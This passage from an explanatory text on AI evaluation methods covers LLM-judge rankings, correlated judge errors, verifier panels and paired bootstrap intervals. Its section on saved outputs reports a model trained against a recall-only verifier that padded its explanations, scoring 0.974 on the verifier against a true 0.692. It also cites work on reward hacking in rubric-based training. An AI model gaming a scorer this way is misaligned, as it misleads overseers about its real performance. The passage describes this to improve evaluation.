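| MTBench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 54% | 56% | 72% |

Allowing for even more variation raised the Omni-MATH figure to 90%, but the ranking's correlation with the true ranking fell slightly between the two Bayesian columns, from 0.77 to 0.75. The "true" Omni-MATH scores also came from a language-model judge, this time one given the reference answers, so they may contain errors too.

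Vossler and colleagues recommend using at least two judges, none of which scores models from its own family. In the main analysis, the evaluator assumes that the judges are consistent, then relaxes this assumption step by step and plots how the ranks change.

### Agreement that isn't independent

If an evaluator applies forty sets of weights to the same saved scores, the same extraction bugs and wrong reference answers affect all forty results. If A beats B in every one, its lead doesn't depend on which of those sets is used, but the evaluator still has only one measurement of A and B.

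Different judges can also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

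All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

### Saved outputs don't predict training

Rescoring shows how a changed scorer would have marked existing outputs, but a model trained against that scorer will produce different ones. For example, the model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained against their recall-only verifier padded its explanations, raising the average number of features cited from 6.1 to 7.4. The verifier's score reached 0.974, although the true score was only 0.692. Rescoring explanations saved before training couldn't have shown how large this gap would become.

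*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the trained system twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a panel to compare two training verifiers. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger one kept improving until the end. The panel still rejected some of the credit newly awarded by the stronger verifier.

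### Sampling error and the paired bootstrap

Sensitivity checks don't account for chance in which questions end up in the test. Suppose two systems answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 120, only the first is right on 20, only the second is right on 8, and both are wrong on 52. The first system scores 70% and the second 64%.

A paired bootstrap estimates how much this 6-point lead could vary:

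1. Draw 200 questions at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the two systems on the drawn questions, using the same questions for both.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Here the interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Drawing separate questions for each system would widen it to roughly −3 to 15, because one system could then get an easier set than the other. Software such as *evalci* (2026) reports the paired interval and a significance test.

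Questions that share material should be drawn together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals in 1,200 pairs, divided into 200 groups, and the pairs within each group share the same background papers. Drawing whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking.

Even with a perfectly repeatable scorer, results still have sampling error from the choice of prompts. Ayyagari averaged out the variation between each judge's runs and resampled only the prompts. On Arena-Hard, five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ten-model ranking were still too close to separate, depending on the judge.

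The evaluator can also bootstrap the crossing weight for systems A and B, recalculating it in every draw and reporting an interval around 0.455. If that interval ran from 0.38 to 0.53, it would include 0.5, or equal weights, and A's lead of 0.700 to 0.675 would be too small for the evaluator to name a winner.
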